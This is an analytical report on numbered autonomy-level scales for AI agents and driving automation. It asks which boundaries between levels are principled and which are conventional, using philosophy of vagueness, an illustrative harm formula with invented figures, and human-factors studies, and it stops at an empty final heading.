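# AI Agent Autonomy Levels: Which Boundaries Are Principled and Which Are Conventional

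## What autonomy levels are and which frameworks use them

Autonomy levels are numbered classes that sort AI systems by how much they do without a person's involvement. They range from software that a person controls at every step to software that takes a goal and pursues it alone. The idea is older than present-day AI. Two researchers drew up a ten-step scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles in 1978, and the car industry has had a six-level scale for automated driving since 2014. Between November 2023 and June 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, the AI company Hugging Face, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Washington published four scales that cover the newer systems that developers call agents.

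All four scales end in something like full autonomy, but they use different criteria, or level boundaries, to separate one level from the next. Some boundaries may mark a real change in what can go wrong or in what a person can still do about it, while others may be conventional, drawn only because the scale needed a dividing line somewhere.

### Agents, and three properties that people confuse

A language model produces an output from an input, such as an answer to a question. In an agent, additional software checks the model's output for requests to use a tool (such as a web browser, code interpreter or email account), runs the tool, and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a request for help in understanding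 the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An agent with a browser, a code interpreter and a word processor can search for reports, download datasets, plot them and write up what it finds.

There is no agreed definition of "agent". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven from the computer science literature. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A 2023 definition requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, without the behaviour being specified in advance. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments." Developers' definitions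 differ too. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which describes language models directing their own processes and use of tools.

OpenAI's definition of an agent includes independence, so a system that needs a person's approval at every step would hardly count as one, even though the lower levels of an autonomy scale describe such systems. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions there. Their definition doesn't specify how much the person does, so the levels can measure it.

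Three properties of agents need separate names.

*Autonomy* is the extent to which an agent operates without its user's involvement. Feng and colleagues describe it as the extent to which an agent "is designed to" operate this way, because they treat autonomy as the developer's choice. In use, an agent may have more or less autonomy than its design provides. The user is whoever or whatever makes the initial request, so it can be another program. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot calls on a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

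*Capability* is what a system can do when tested, regardless of what it is allowed to do in practice. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run by itself on a simple, well-scoped task. In *Position*, a paper on levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that greater capability "unlocks" more autonomous ways of using a system but does not determine which one people should choose.

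Feng and colleagues use *agency* to mean the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out, with "intention" taken loosely enough to cover software. An agent's agency grows with the tools it has. Their example of high autonomy with low agency is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs all day in the background of an application and processes large volumes of sums with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

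Other writers do not distinguish autonomy from agency. Mitchell and colleagues treat "autonomous" and "agentic" as near-synonyms, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The same term may therefore mean different things on two scales.

### Two older scales

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) covers the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but the original report was never intended to provide it.

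The original table runs to three pages, and later writers usually print a condensed version. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, give all ten levels, in substance as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human takes every decision and action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
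5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and afterwards always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

The criterion that separates one level from the next changes along the scale. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the human sees, levels 5 and 6 in whether the computer acts when the human doesn't respond, and levels 7 to 9 in what the human learns afterward. Gao and colleagues also reproduce a coarser grouping, which O'Neill and colleagues published in 2022: no agent autonomy at levels 1 to 4, partial autonomy at levels 5 and 6, and high autonomy from level 7 up. Under that grouping, a computer that recommends a single option is in the same class as one that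 does nothing.

The driving scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose standard J3016 first appeared in 2014 and kept its six levels in the 2021 revision. It depends on three technical terms. The *dynamic driving task* is the work of driving from moment to moment: steering, braking and accelerating, but also watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle, typically bringing the car to a safe stop. The *operational design domain* is that set of conditions, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. Warg, Thorsén and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles*, summarise the levels:

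- **Level 0, no automation.** The driver does the whole driving task, perhaps with the aid of active safety systems.
- **Level 1, driver assistance.** Within a limited domain, the system either steers or controls speed, on a sustained basis. The driver does the rest.
- **Level 2, partial automation.** The system does both. The driver does the rest and supervises the system.
- **Level 3, conditional automation.** The system does the whole driving task within a limited domain, but a user must be ready to take over on request.
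- **Level 4, high automation.** The system also handles the fallback, still within a limited domain, and needs no intervention from the user.
- **Level 5, full automation.** The domain has no limits, which means that the system can drive on any road, in any conditions, that a proficient human driver could manage.

The boundaries between SAE levels also rest on several different criteria. The system takes over watching the road from the driver at level 3 and takes over the fallback at level 4. Level 5 keeps the same division of labour as level 4 and changes only the domain. Judging how well either scale has served its users requires evidence from driving and industrial automation, and Warg and colleagues already note complaints about ambiguity and misuse of the SAE levels.

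### Four scales for AI agents

Recent frameworks borrow from these two in different ways. Morris and colleagues cite the SAE levels as a model of how a shared scale can make discussion of policy and progress clearer. They distinguish their levels from Sheridan's line of work, which they say looks at automation from the computer's side and measures how much control a designer hands over. Their levels describe the style of interaction, from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to agent.

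Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels directly, replacing the driver with a "principal", the person or system that directs the agent. They profile an agent on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how far it can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality.

The scale of Mitchell and colleagues draws little on either earlier scale. Its levels depend on what the model controls in the program's execution: nothing, which of two branches runs, which tool is called and with what inputs, whether another step follows, or the writing and running of new code. Feng and colleagues instead name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their levels differ mainly in which control channels the user keeps, meaning the ways to affect a running agent by seeing, editing, approving, taking over or shutting down.

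| Framework | Date | Levels | What separates the levels | Wording of the top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | November 2023 | 6 (0 to 5) | Style of human-AI interaction | "AI as an Agent": "fully autonomous AI" |
| Mitchell and colleagues | February 2025 | 5 | What the model controls in the program | "Fully autonomous agent": "Model creates & executes new code" |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | April 2025 | 6 (A.0 to A.5) | Need for the principal's oversight (one of four dimensions) | "Full autonomy": "able to perform all tasks without oversight or control" |
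| Feng and colleagues | June 2025 | 5 (L1 to L5) | Role of the user | "User as an observer": an "emergency off switch but no means for user involvement otherwise" |

The frameworks can rate the same agent quite differently. Feng and colleagues would place the calculator agent that runs all day unsupervised at or near the top of their scale, since no user takes part. Mitchell and colleagues would probably class it as a "tool call" system, the third of their five levels, because the model can only choose inputs for a function that a developer wrote. A second example is a coding agent that writes and runs its own programs but must get its user's approval before anything consequential. By the wording of their table, Mitchell and colleagues would put it at the top. Feng and colleagues would put it at L4 at the highest, and on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale it fits A.3, where the system does most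 tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical determinations.

### Why the lines matter

These disagreements matter because most of the scales are meant to guide decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that levels help determine what kind of oversight an agent needs, and where and when it needs it. Without levels, they write, rules would treat very different agents alike, creating needless barriers in some places and dangerous gaps in others. A misplaced boundary does the same damage on a smaller scale, because agents just below it are exempt from a requirement they should meet, or agents just above it must meet one unnecessarily.

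Feng and colleagues give an example of this. Some companies' safety frameworks, including the Anthropic and Google DeepMind versions current when they wrote, set risk thresholds by whether a system can complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously, such as generating its own revenue. Suppose an L5 agent manages this alone, while an L4 agent fails only because it needs somebody to click "approve". The test would rank the L4 agent as safer, although a user could remove the difference with one click. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which a third party states the highest level at which a given agent may operate in a given environment. Developers could then focus their tests on long-term planning in L4 and L5 agents, and on the timing of requests for feedback in L2 and L3 agents.

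Organisations have begun to use levels in this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026 by Liu, Saxena and Asthana of the Responsible AI Institute, uses Feng and colleagues' five levels as one input to a risk rating for agents that companies build in-house. L1 and L2 correspond to low risk, L3 and L4 to medium, and L5 to high. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how reversible its actions are and how sensitive its data is. An agent falls in the highest tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at L5. Controls for that tier include third-party validation, while those for the middle tier include a kill switch and enhanced monitoring.

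So the boundary between L4 and L5 can change an agent's obligations all by itself. The boundary between L2 and L3 counts for much less. It is supposed to tip cases on the border between low and medium, but under the published rules an agent with every score at 1 is low and an agent with any score of 2 is at least medium, which seems to leave no border for it to decide. (Human supervision is also one of the twelve dimensions, so autonomy enters the rating twice.)

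A second example attaches duties to levels more directly. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud computing security, published *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, in which its chief executive, Reavis (2026), sets out a six-level scale explicitly modelled on SAE J3016. At Level 1 a person approves each action, at Level 2 a person approves a whole plan, and at Level 3 the agent acts freely within set boundaries and escalates anything outside them. A business owner might approve a Level 1 system, a manager and the security team a Level 2 system, a formal review board a Level 3 system, and executives a Level 4 system, with documented acceptance of the risk. Reviews might be yearly at Level 1 and weekly at Level 4. Reavis considers Level 5, where the system sets its own goals, unfit for use in companies today.

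Researchers also use levels to describe the agents they study, sometimes from scales that are not in the table. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that sent email, ran shell commands and managed files, rates them L2 on another six-level scale, which Mirsky proposed in 2025. An L3 agent on that scale must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human, which the study's agents could not do reliably. Feng and colleagues define L2 by an unrelated criterion, that the agent shares planning and work with its user.

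Reavis calls his scale an invitation to a conversation and leaves the number of levels open. He notes that SAE uses six and that three might work as well: human-controlled, bounded autonomy and broad autonomy.

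## What makes a boundary principled rather than conventional

The number of levels in a scale may be a free choice even when there is a strong reason to put one of the boundaries exactly where it is. Reavis allows that three levels might serve as well as six, but this does not show that the placement of every boundary is a matter of taste.

A boundary is *principled* if crossing it changes the risk or the user's oversight in kind, or abruptly in degree, so that moving the line would need a reason. It is *conventional* if someone could move it somewhat without weakening the case for it. Conventional boundaries can still be useful, because sometimes having a line matters much more than its exact position.

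### The sorites argument

The sorites paradox seems to call every boundary on an autonomy scale into question. In a series of agents that each take 1,000 actions a week, the first could ask its user to approve all 1,000, the second 999, and so on down to an agent that never asks.

An agent that asks its user to approve each of its thousand actions is clearly under supervision. One unapproved action in a thousand can't be the difference between supervision and no supervision, so an agent that asks 999 times is also supervised. The same reasoning applies to an agent that asks 998 times, and repeating it leads to the conclusion that an agent that never asks is supervised too.

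This is a sorites argument, from the Greek word for "heap". The argument goes that one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, last revised 2025).

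An argument of this type has to meet at least three conditions:

1. There is a series of values, ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies (number of grains, number of requests for approval).
2. Neighbouring values differ so little that if the word fits one, it seems to fit the other. Philosophers call this property tolerance.
3. The word is true of the first value and false of the last.

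The agents in the example meet all three. The argument also works in reverse. An agent that never asks is not under supervision, and adding one request in a thousand can't change that. Repeating that step implies that no agent is under supervision, even one that asks every time.

Reasoning that supports both conclusions must contain a mistake, and philosophers disagree about where it is. Most reject one of the premises. Epistemicists hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Supervaluationists hold that the word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, each with a cut-off, but that no number of grains is the cut-off in all of them. Degree theorists think that "this is a heap" becomes more true as the pile grows, and contextualists think that the boundary shifts while a speaker works through the series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists a drastic reply,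 that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing.

Which reply is right matters little for autonomy levels, because the two ends of the series differ under all of them. Even if "supervised" strictly applied to no agent, a user who sees 1,000 requests would have 1,000 more chances to stop a mistake than a user who sees none. The supervaluationist picture does fit a conventional boundary rather well, though, because several placements of the line are acceptable, many others are not, and whoever writes the scale has to pick one.

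### Safeguards that are either there or not

The sorites argument depends on a long series of small steps, but some of what matters about an agent doesn't change in small steps. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, Kolber (2016) illustrates what he calls a smooth relationship with a dimmer switch, which brightens the light gradually as the knob turns gradually. An ordinary wall switch, by contrast, has only two positions.

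The share of its actions that an agent takes alone can be anything from none to all, like the dimmer's setting. But for any single payment, the user either has a chance to refuse before the money leaves or doesn't. An off switch also either exists or doesn't. No series of slightly different agents connects one that its user can shut down to one that its user can't. The step between them is large, so the tolerance condition fails and the argument doesn't apply.

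How well a safeguard works varies by degree. An off switch may take effect in a second or in an hour, and a user may read each request closely or barely glance at it. A series of slower and slower off switches would create a new sorites problem. The presence of a safeguard is still a good candidate for a principled boundary, but it doesn't determine how much protection the safeguard gives.

### Arbitrary in its exact place, justified as a line

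A line can still be worth having where the steps really are small. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey article in *Philosophy Compass*, uses the example of speed limits. A limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as a limit of 30, but this doesn't matter as long as the limit is in the right range. Vagueness in the middle of a continuum shows at most that some decisions there will be somewhat arbitrary, not that the two ends are morally equivalent.

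The age of majority is similar. People don't become fit to sign a contract the moment they turn 18, and a cutoff of 17 or 19 might do as well. But a bank can check a date of birth in seconds, whereas it has no good way to check maturity, and a fixed age lets everyone know in advance whether they qualify.

These examples answer only one kind of objection. Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, separates two complaints about slopes. In a "horrible result" argument, the critic objects to what lies at the bottom. His example is research on human embryos left over from fertility treatment, where the law allows experiments for a limited period and critics fear that the period will grow until researchers experiment on developed embryos. In an "arbitrary result" argument, the critic objects to there being a slope at all. The speed limit is a fair reply to an arbitrary result argument,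 such as the complaint that the line between two autonomy levels could as well have gone elsewhere. But showing that 30 is in the right range doesn't answer someone who fears that companies will start by freeing agents from approval on small matters and end by freeing them on large ones, because that person is predicting a horrible result.

Leaving a boundary vague also causes problems. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* describes a case from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. The law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time", and each defendant in a series of otherwise identical cases has waited slightly longer than the last. A single day shouldn't decide anybody's case, yet at some point a court must try one defendant and release the next. The law then treats like cases differently and becomes hard to predict. Endicott still doesn't recommend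 precision everywhere, because a precise rule can also be arbitrary if it doesn't reflect the reasons for having a rule. A limit of exactly 90 days would be easy to apply, but it would sometimes free people whose trials were delayed for good reasons.

Nobody can say whether a line is in the right place without knowing its purpose. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2021) imagines a hundred women lined up by height and a person who must mark where "tall" begins. Without knowing whether the point is to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball, one person might count the tallest 10% and another the tallest 40%, and neither would be wrong. Kolber thinks American jurors face much the same task when they decide whether a driver's recklessness was "extreme" enough for murder rather than manslaughter, usually without knowing the sentence for each. Orin Kerr, another law professor, also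 argues for drawing lines by identifying the values at stake and choosing the rule that best serves them. Similarly, we can't judge where a numbered autonomy level should begin until someone specifies what follows from being in it.

The consequences attached to a boundary also determine how much a misplaced line matters. Kolber argues that when consequences change gradually along a scale, a slightly misplaced line makes the outcome slightly wrong. When they change abruptly, which he calls a "bumpy" relationship, a small error in placing the line can greatly distort the outcome. The Responsible AI Institute's classification is bumpy at L5 because it puts every L5 agent in the highest risk tier, whatever its other scores. That is reasonable if the risk itself jumps at L5. If the risk rises gradually, the jump comes only from the rule, and agents just either side of the line are treated very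 differently despite posing nearly the same danger. Kolber's remedy in criminal law is to make punishment more gradual. The equivalent for agents would be to increase review frequency or audit sample size step by step, and to keep abrupt changes for boundaries where the risk also changes abruptly.

### Whether people keep to a line

A line can be reasonable (there is a good argument for it) without being effective (people keep to it). *Slippery Slope Arguments* draws a related contrast between logical slopes, where the claim is that no principled distinction exists between the cases, and empirical slopes, where the claim is that people will fail to distinguish them for contingent psychological reasons. Asgeirsson explicitly connects slope arguments to the sorites paradox. Any workable reply to the paradox defeats a slope argument that depends on it, so the respectable slope arguments rely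 mostly on evidence about likely consequences. *Living on a Slippery Slope* points out that even if somebody shows where to draw the line, people and institutions may slide across it anyway.

*Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes an illustration that Williams borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Experts kept accepting Han van Meegeren's increasingly bad forgeries of Vermeer because they compared each new picture with a set of "Vermeers" that already included the earlier fakes. It became obvious how awful the late forgeries were only when they were compared with genuine Vermeers alone. A company could relax an approval rule in the same way, by letting an agent send internal emails without approval, then emails to customers, then small refunds, and comparing each exemption with the previous one rather than with the original rule.

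Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. The psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford asked people whether a region deserved the status of an area of outstanding natural beauty, given the number of wild animal species living there. Some who said no then learned that a region with a similar number had received the status, and a significant number of them changed their minds. According to the survey, similarity is harder to measure in moral questions because they don't come with a number. The result may carry over better to approval thresholds that do, such as the size of a payment, though the experiments didn't involve any.

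A fixed line, even an arbitrary one, is one defence against slippery slopes. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* lists an arbitrary stopping rule among the ways of coping with them. But an organisation's confidence that its line will hold is weak evidence that it will. People are imperfect at keeping to distinctions, and *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* adds that they are also imperfect at judging which distinctions they are good at keeping to.

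### Five tests for a boundary

These considerations suggest five questions to ask about any boundary between autonomy levels. This report uses them to compare the frameworks, but they are not an established method.

- *Control:* does the user lose a control channel when an agent crosses the boundary?
- *Jump:* does expected harm change sharply?
- *Observation:* can an outsider tell which side of the boundary an agent is on?
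- *Stability:* does the line hold when the agent's tools, model or environment change?
- *Ordering:* do other frameworks rank the same agents the same way?

The control and jump criteria bear directly on whether a boundary is principled, and ordering gives indirect evidence. Observation and stability matter more for whether people can use the boundary, and a conventional boundary may do well on both, as the age of majority does.

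The control test does not require an estimate of how often the agent fails, because a developer can usually tell from the design whether the user can edit a plan, refuse an action or stop the program. It also covers failures that nobody foresaw, since a user who can shut an agent down can do so for any reason. The test misleads when the user has control in the design but not in practice, as when a user approves every request without reading it. How often this happens has to be measured. The test can also exaggerate how much a lack of control matters. The user of Feng and colleagues' calculator agent has no part in its work, but a calculator does little that a user would need to veto.

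### Expected harm, with invented numbers

The jump test needs some way of estimating harm. A simple formula is enough to show what the answer depends on:

**expected harm = N × e × u × s**

Here N is the number of consequential actions the agent takes, e is its error rate, u is the share of errors that nobody catches before they do damage, and s is the average severity of an uncaught error. Autonomy affects u most directly, because approval is a way of catching errors.

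All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 consequential actions with an error rate of 1%, which makes 10 errors.

| Who approves the actions | Errors made | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful approver | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| A careless approver | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Nobody | 10 | 0% | 10 |

Removing the careful approver raises the number of remaining errors from two to ten, while removing the careless one raises it from nine to ten. The boundary between an agent that needs approval and one that doesn't is therefore a large jump in the first case and almost none in the second, although the agent and the wording of the level are identical. Applying the jump test requires knowing what approvers do as well as how the level is defined.

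Crossing the boundary may change other terms too. An agent that doesn't have to wait for its user can work faster. If it takes 5,000 actions in the time it used to take 1,000, it makes 50 errors, and removing even the careless approver now multiplies the harm by more than five. But a user who approves nothing and watches the agent's log might shut it down after the third error, while the careless approver lets nine through. An attentive observer can do better than an inattentive approver, provided that the errors show up in the log and the first three aren't disastrous.

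Severity can reverse the order. Suppose one agent makes payments that a careful approver must approve, and each uncaught error does 100 units of harm. Two errors get through, so the expected harm is 200. A second agent writes drafts that nobody approves, and each error does 1 unit of harm. All ten errors get through, so the expected harm is 10, a twentieth of the expected harm from the agent with less autonomy.

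The reversal doesn't depend on these particular figures. If two agents take the same number of actions and have the same error rate, the approved agent does more harm whenever its errors are more than 1/u times as harmful as the other's. That threshold is 5 for the careful approver (u = 0.2) and about 1.1 for the careless one (u = 0.9).

The approval boundary still has meaning, but a fair test has to compare the same agent doing the same work with and without an approver. The payments agent causes 200 units of harm with its approver and would cause 1,000 without one. The drafting agent causes 10 without an approver and would cause 2 with one. Approval reduces harm by a factor of five in both cases, but it prevents 800 units of harm in payments and 8 in drafts. A regulator who wanted to reduce total harm would require approval for payments and might well not require it for drafts.

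The formula treats errors as separate events that each do average damage, but a single misread instruction can spoil a thousand actions at once, and one rare disaster can outweigh all the ordinary mistakes. It also uses the same u for every error. An approver probably catches the obvious errors and misses the subtle ones, so if the subtle ones also do more damage, approval prevents less damage than the 80% suggests.

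### Observation, stability and ordering

A boundary that outsiders can't observe is hard to put in a rule or a certificate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 depends on which determinations are "critical", and two assessors could disagree about that, just as two juries could disagree about "extreme" recklessness. It is easier to establish whether an agent has an approval step. But rule-makers may then choose boundaries because they are easy to check rather than because they matter, which is Endicott's worry about precise rules. An auditor can count approval requests far more easily than find out whether anybody read them, and a rule that requires only the requests will produce many that may go unread.

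Stability matters because agents change more often than cars or undersea vehicles do. A developer can replace the model or add a tool overnight, and if that moves the agent to another level, the earlier assessment is out of date. A requirement that every payment pass through a separate approval program would still hold after a change of model, at least as long as the agent had no other way to pay. But a boundary can also be stable because it leaves out something important. If an agent with an off switch is moved from a test account to a live one, its level may stay the same even though each error can now do far more harm. The stability test also misses cases where the agent stays the same but its users gradually check it less.

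Agreement between frameworks is some evidence that a boundary tracks a real difference between agents rather than one author's preferences. The evidence is weaker when the frameworks derive from the same source. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE driving levels, as did Reavis, and a boundary that appears in both scales may come from the SAE levels. Frameworks can also disagree without either being wrong. The calculator agent ranks above the coding agent on Feng and colleagues' scale and below it on Mitchell and colleagues' because the two scales measure different things. A rule for agents "above level 3" would therefore cover different agents depending on which scale it used.

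## What driving and industrial automation scales showed

Airlines, carmakers and industrial engineers used numbered levels of automation long before anyone applied them to AI agents. Their experience is useful because people had to work on either side of the boundaries between levels. Driving has the strongest candidates for principled boundaries. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have also run experiments on what happens to people at different levels when the automation fails.

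### Who watches the road and who takes over

Between SAE levels 2 and 3, the driver's duty to watch the road ends. A car can take over more of the driving in small steps, but this duty can't shrink gradually, because the design either relies on the driver to notice a pedestrian or it doesn't. Treating a level 2 car as a level 3 car is also dangerous, because nobody is then watching for the hazards that the system can't handle.

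According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, SAE's own chart of the levels marks this line by using two colours to separate levels that require human supervision from those that don't. J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), excludes systems that only warn of hazards, partly because a warning doesn't change the driver's role.

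The boundary between levels 3 and 4 concerns what happens when the driver doesn't respond. A level 3 car may reach the edge of its operational design domain and signal the driver to take over while the driver is asleep. Level 3 is defined for a driver who is ready to take over, and the definition doesn't guarantee protection if the driver isn't. A level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop without help.

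Rival classifications help show whether these lines reflect something about driving or only SAE's drafting. Warg and colleagues summarise proposals from Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer, and Mobileye, a supplier of automated driving technology. The proposals match the SAE levels roughly as follows.

| What the person in the car does | SAE | Koopman | Mobileye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives, with some assistance | 0 and 1 | Driver assistance | Eyes-on/hands-on |
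| Watches while the car steers and controls its speed | 2 | Supervised automation | Eyes-on/hands-off |
| May look away but must take over on request | 3 | No category | Eyes-off/hands-off, but only if the car can also stop safely by itself |
| Nothing that safety depends on | 4 and 5 | Autonomous operation | Eyes-off/hands-off, or no driver |

Koopman adds a category for test vehicles with trained safety drivers. Both schemes separate cars that need supervision from cars that don't, and the driving-software company Zenseact uses only this distinction. These proposals were meant to improve on the SAE levels and kept the distinction, though they aren't fully independent evidence because their originators knew those levels.

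Level 3 has less support. Koopman has no category for an ordinary driver who may look away but must still take over. Mobileye lets the driver look away only if the car can reach a safe stop when the driver doesn't respond, which SAE requires only from level 4. Under either scheme, the SAE boundaries on either side of level 3 largely merge, because a driver may stop watching only when the car can cope without a driver.

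SAE has also had trouble explaining the difference between levels 3 and 4. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists clearer language on that distinction as the chief change in that year's revision, seven years after the standard first appeared. The revision also added terms for remote support, because a car that needs no driver may still need human help. Warg and colleagues give the example of a car that stops for a police officer's signal and then blocks traffic until a human gets it moving again. A level 4 car can stay safe without its user, but it may need help to finish a trip.

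### Drivers as supervisors

A boundary can mark a real division of duties and still fail in practice, because people may not do their part. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) makes this case against level 2. It begins with Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla's position was that Huang knew its Autopilot system was imperfect and that he wasn't paying attention to the road despite several warnings. Canellas and Haga describe this as the standard response. By the time they wrote, they had counted six fatal accidents involving Tesla and Uber automated vehicles, five of them in Teslas at level 2.

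Canellas and Haga argue that level 2 leaves the driver with whatever tasks the system can't do, regardless of whether a person can do them. The driver has to watch for long periods with little else to do, which people are bad at, then recognise that the system has reached its limits and immediately take over all the driving. Canellas and Haga compare this to a two-person team in which only one member has seen the instructions. The other has to take over without warning at some unknown point and finish the job, and gets all the blame if the team fails.

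The FAA, the US aviation regulator, similarly tells designers to give users meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because awareness of a system's state "cannot be sustained passively". Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board, whose report called a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 an example of what can happen when designers introduce automation "without adequate consideration of the human element".

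Six fatal accidents can't show that level 2 cars are more dangerous than ordinary ones without a count of the miles driven. Tesla maintained that attentive drivers are safer with Autopilot than without it, but the dispute is about whether the system makes it too hard to stay attentive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed evidence. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, and some found that it left them with a poor level of mental workload. Others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

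If drivers do stop watching, a higher level isn't always more dangerous. A level 2 car with an inattentive driver lacks the supervisor its designers relied on, while a level 4 car on the same road doesn't need one.

The level doesn't reveal this problem. Canellas and Haga point out that, according to the standard, levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. A car therefore remains at level 2 even if its driver reads a phone for the whole journey. One car can also have several features at different levels, so the driver needs to know which is switched on.

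### Automation that informs and automation that decides

Industrial systems raise another difficulty, which is that a machine can automate one part of a job completely and leave another part to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided automation into four classes of function, which later researchers call stages. Medical equipment gives an example of each:

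1. **Information acquisition.** A monitor draws attention to an abnormal reading.
2. **Information analysis.** A program combines several readings into a diagnosis.
3. **Decision and action selection.** The program recommends or chooses a treatment.
4. **Action implementation.** An infusion pump delivers the drug.

Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of four settings rather than one level. Some profiles can't be ranked against each other. For example, one system might make the diagnosis alone and leave the treatment to a doctor, while another leaves the diagnosis to a doctor and then chooses and delivers the drug. The model provides no way to weigh automation of an earlier stage against automation of later ones.

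A 2014 meta-analysis used these stages to pool 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a stage or extended to a later stage, and every pair in the experiments could be ranked this way.

The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by how well people did, treating conditions as tied if the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The averages were as follows.

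| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it broke down and people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help when it worked and hurt when it failed. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance, and the awareness result was barely significant.

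Six of the experiments compared automation that only informed people with automation that also selected actions. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown went from −0.34 to −0.90. The researchers concluded that the boundary between the second and third stages is critical. Their explanation is that people who choose the actions themselves keep track of the situation and so are better prepared to take over.

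The numbers support a principled boundary here less firmly than they seem to. The researchers made the comparison after seeing the overall results. Kendall's tau also measures how consistently one ranking follows another, not how large the differences are. An experiment with two conditions gets −1 whenever the difference is significant, whether people did slightly worse or disastrously worse. A move from −0.34 to −0.90 therefore doesn't show that the damage nearly tripled, and the jump test depends on the size of the damage. The researchers also found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. This suggests that the damage grows gradually with automation, perhaps faster at this boundary, rather than jumping there.

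A second problem is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, as Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Two of those four are among the six experiments that crossed the critical boundary, but neither has a figure for performance after a breakdown. The −0.90 must therefore come from at most four experiments, all on students.

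The results for professionals look different. In an experiment with air traffic controllers, the amount of automation had zero correlation with every measure, including performance after a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation made no difference to the operators' routine performance or workload, and their awareness of the situation improved.

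A zero here is weak evidence of no effect, because the ranking method gives a zero whenever an experiment is too small to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the findings may hold for simple work settings but dispute applying them to complex ones.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested pilots working with a computer that located and identified targets. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled weapon release than under full automation. This is only one experiment, but it fits the idea that leaving the final decision to a person keeps them engaged.

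### Objections to numbered levels in general

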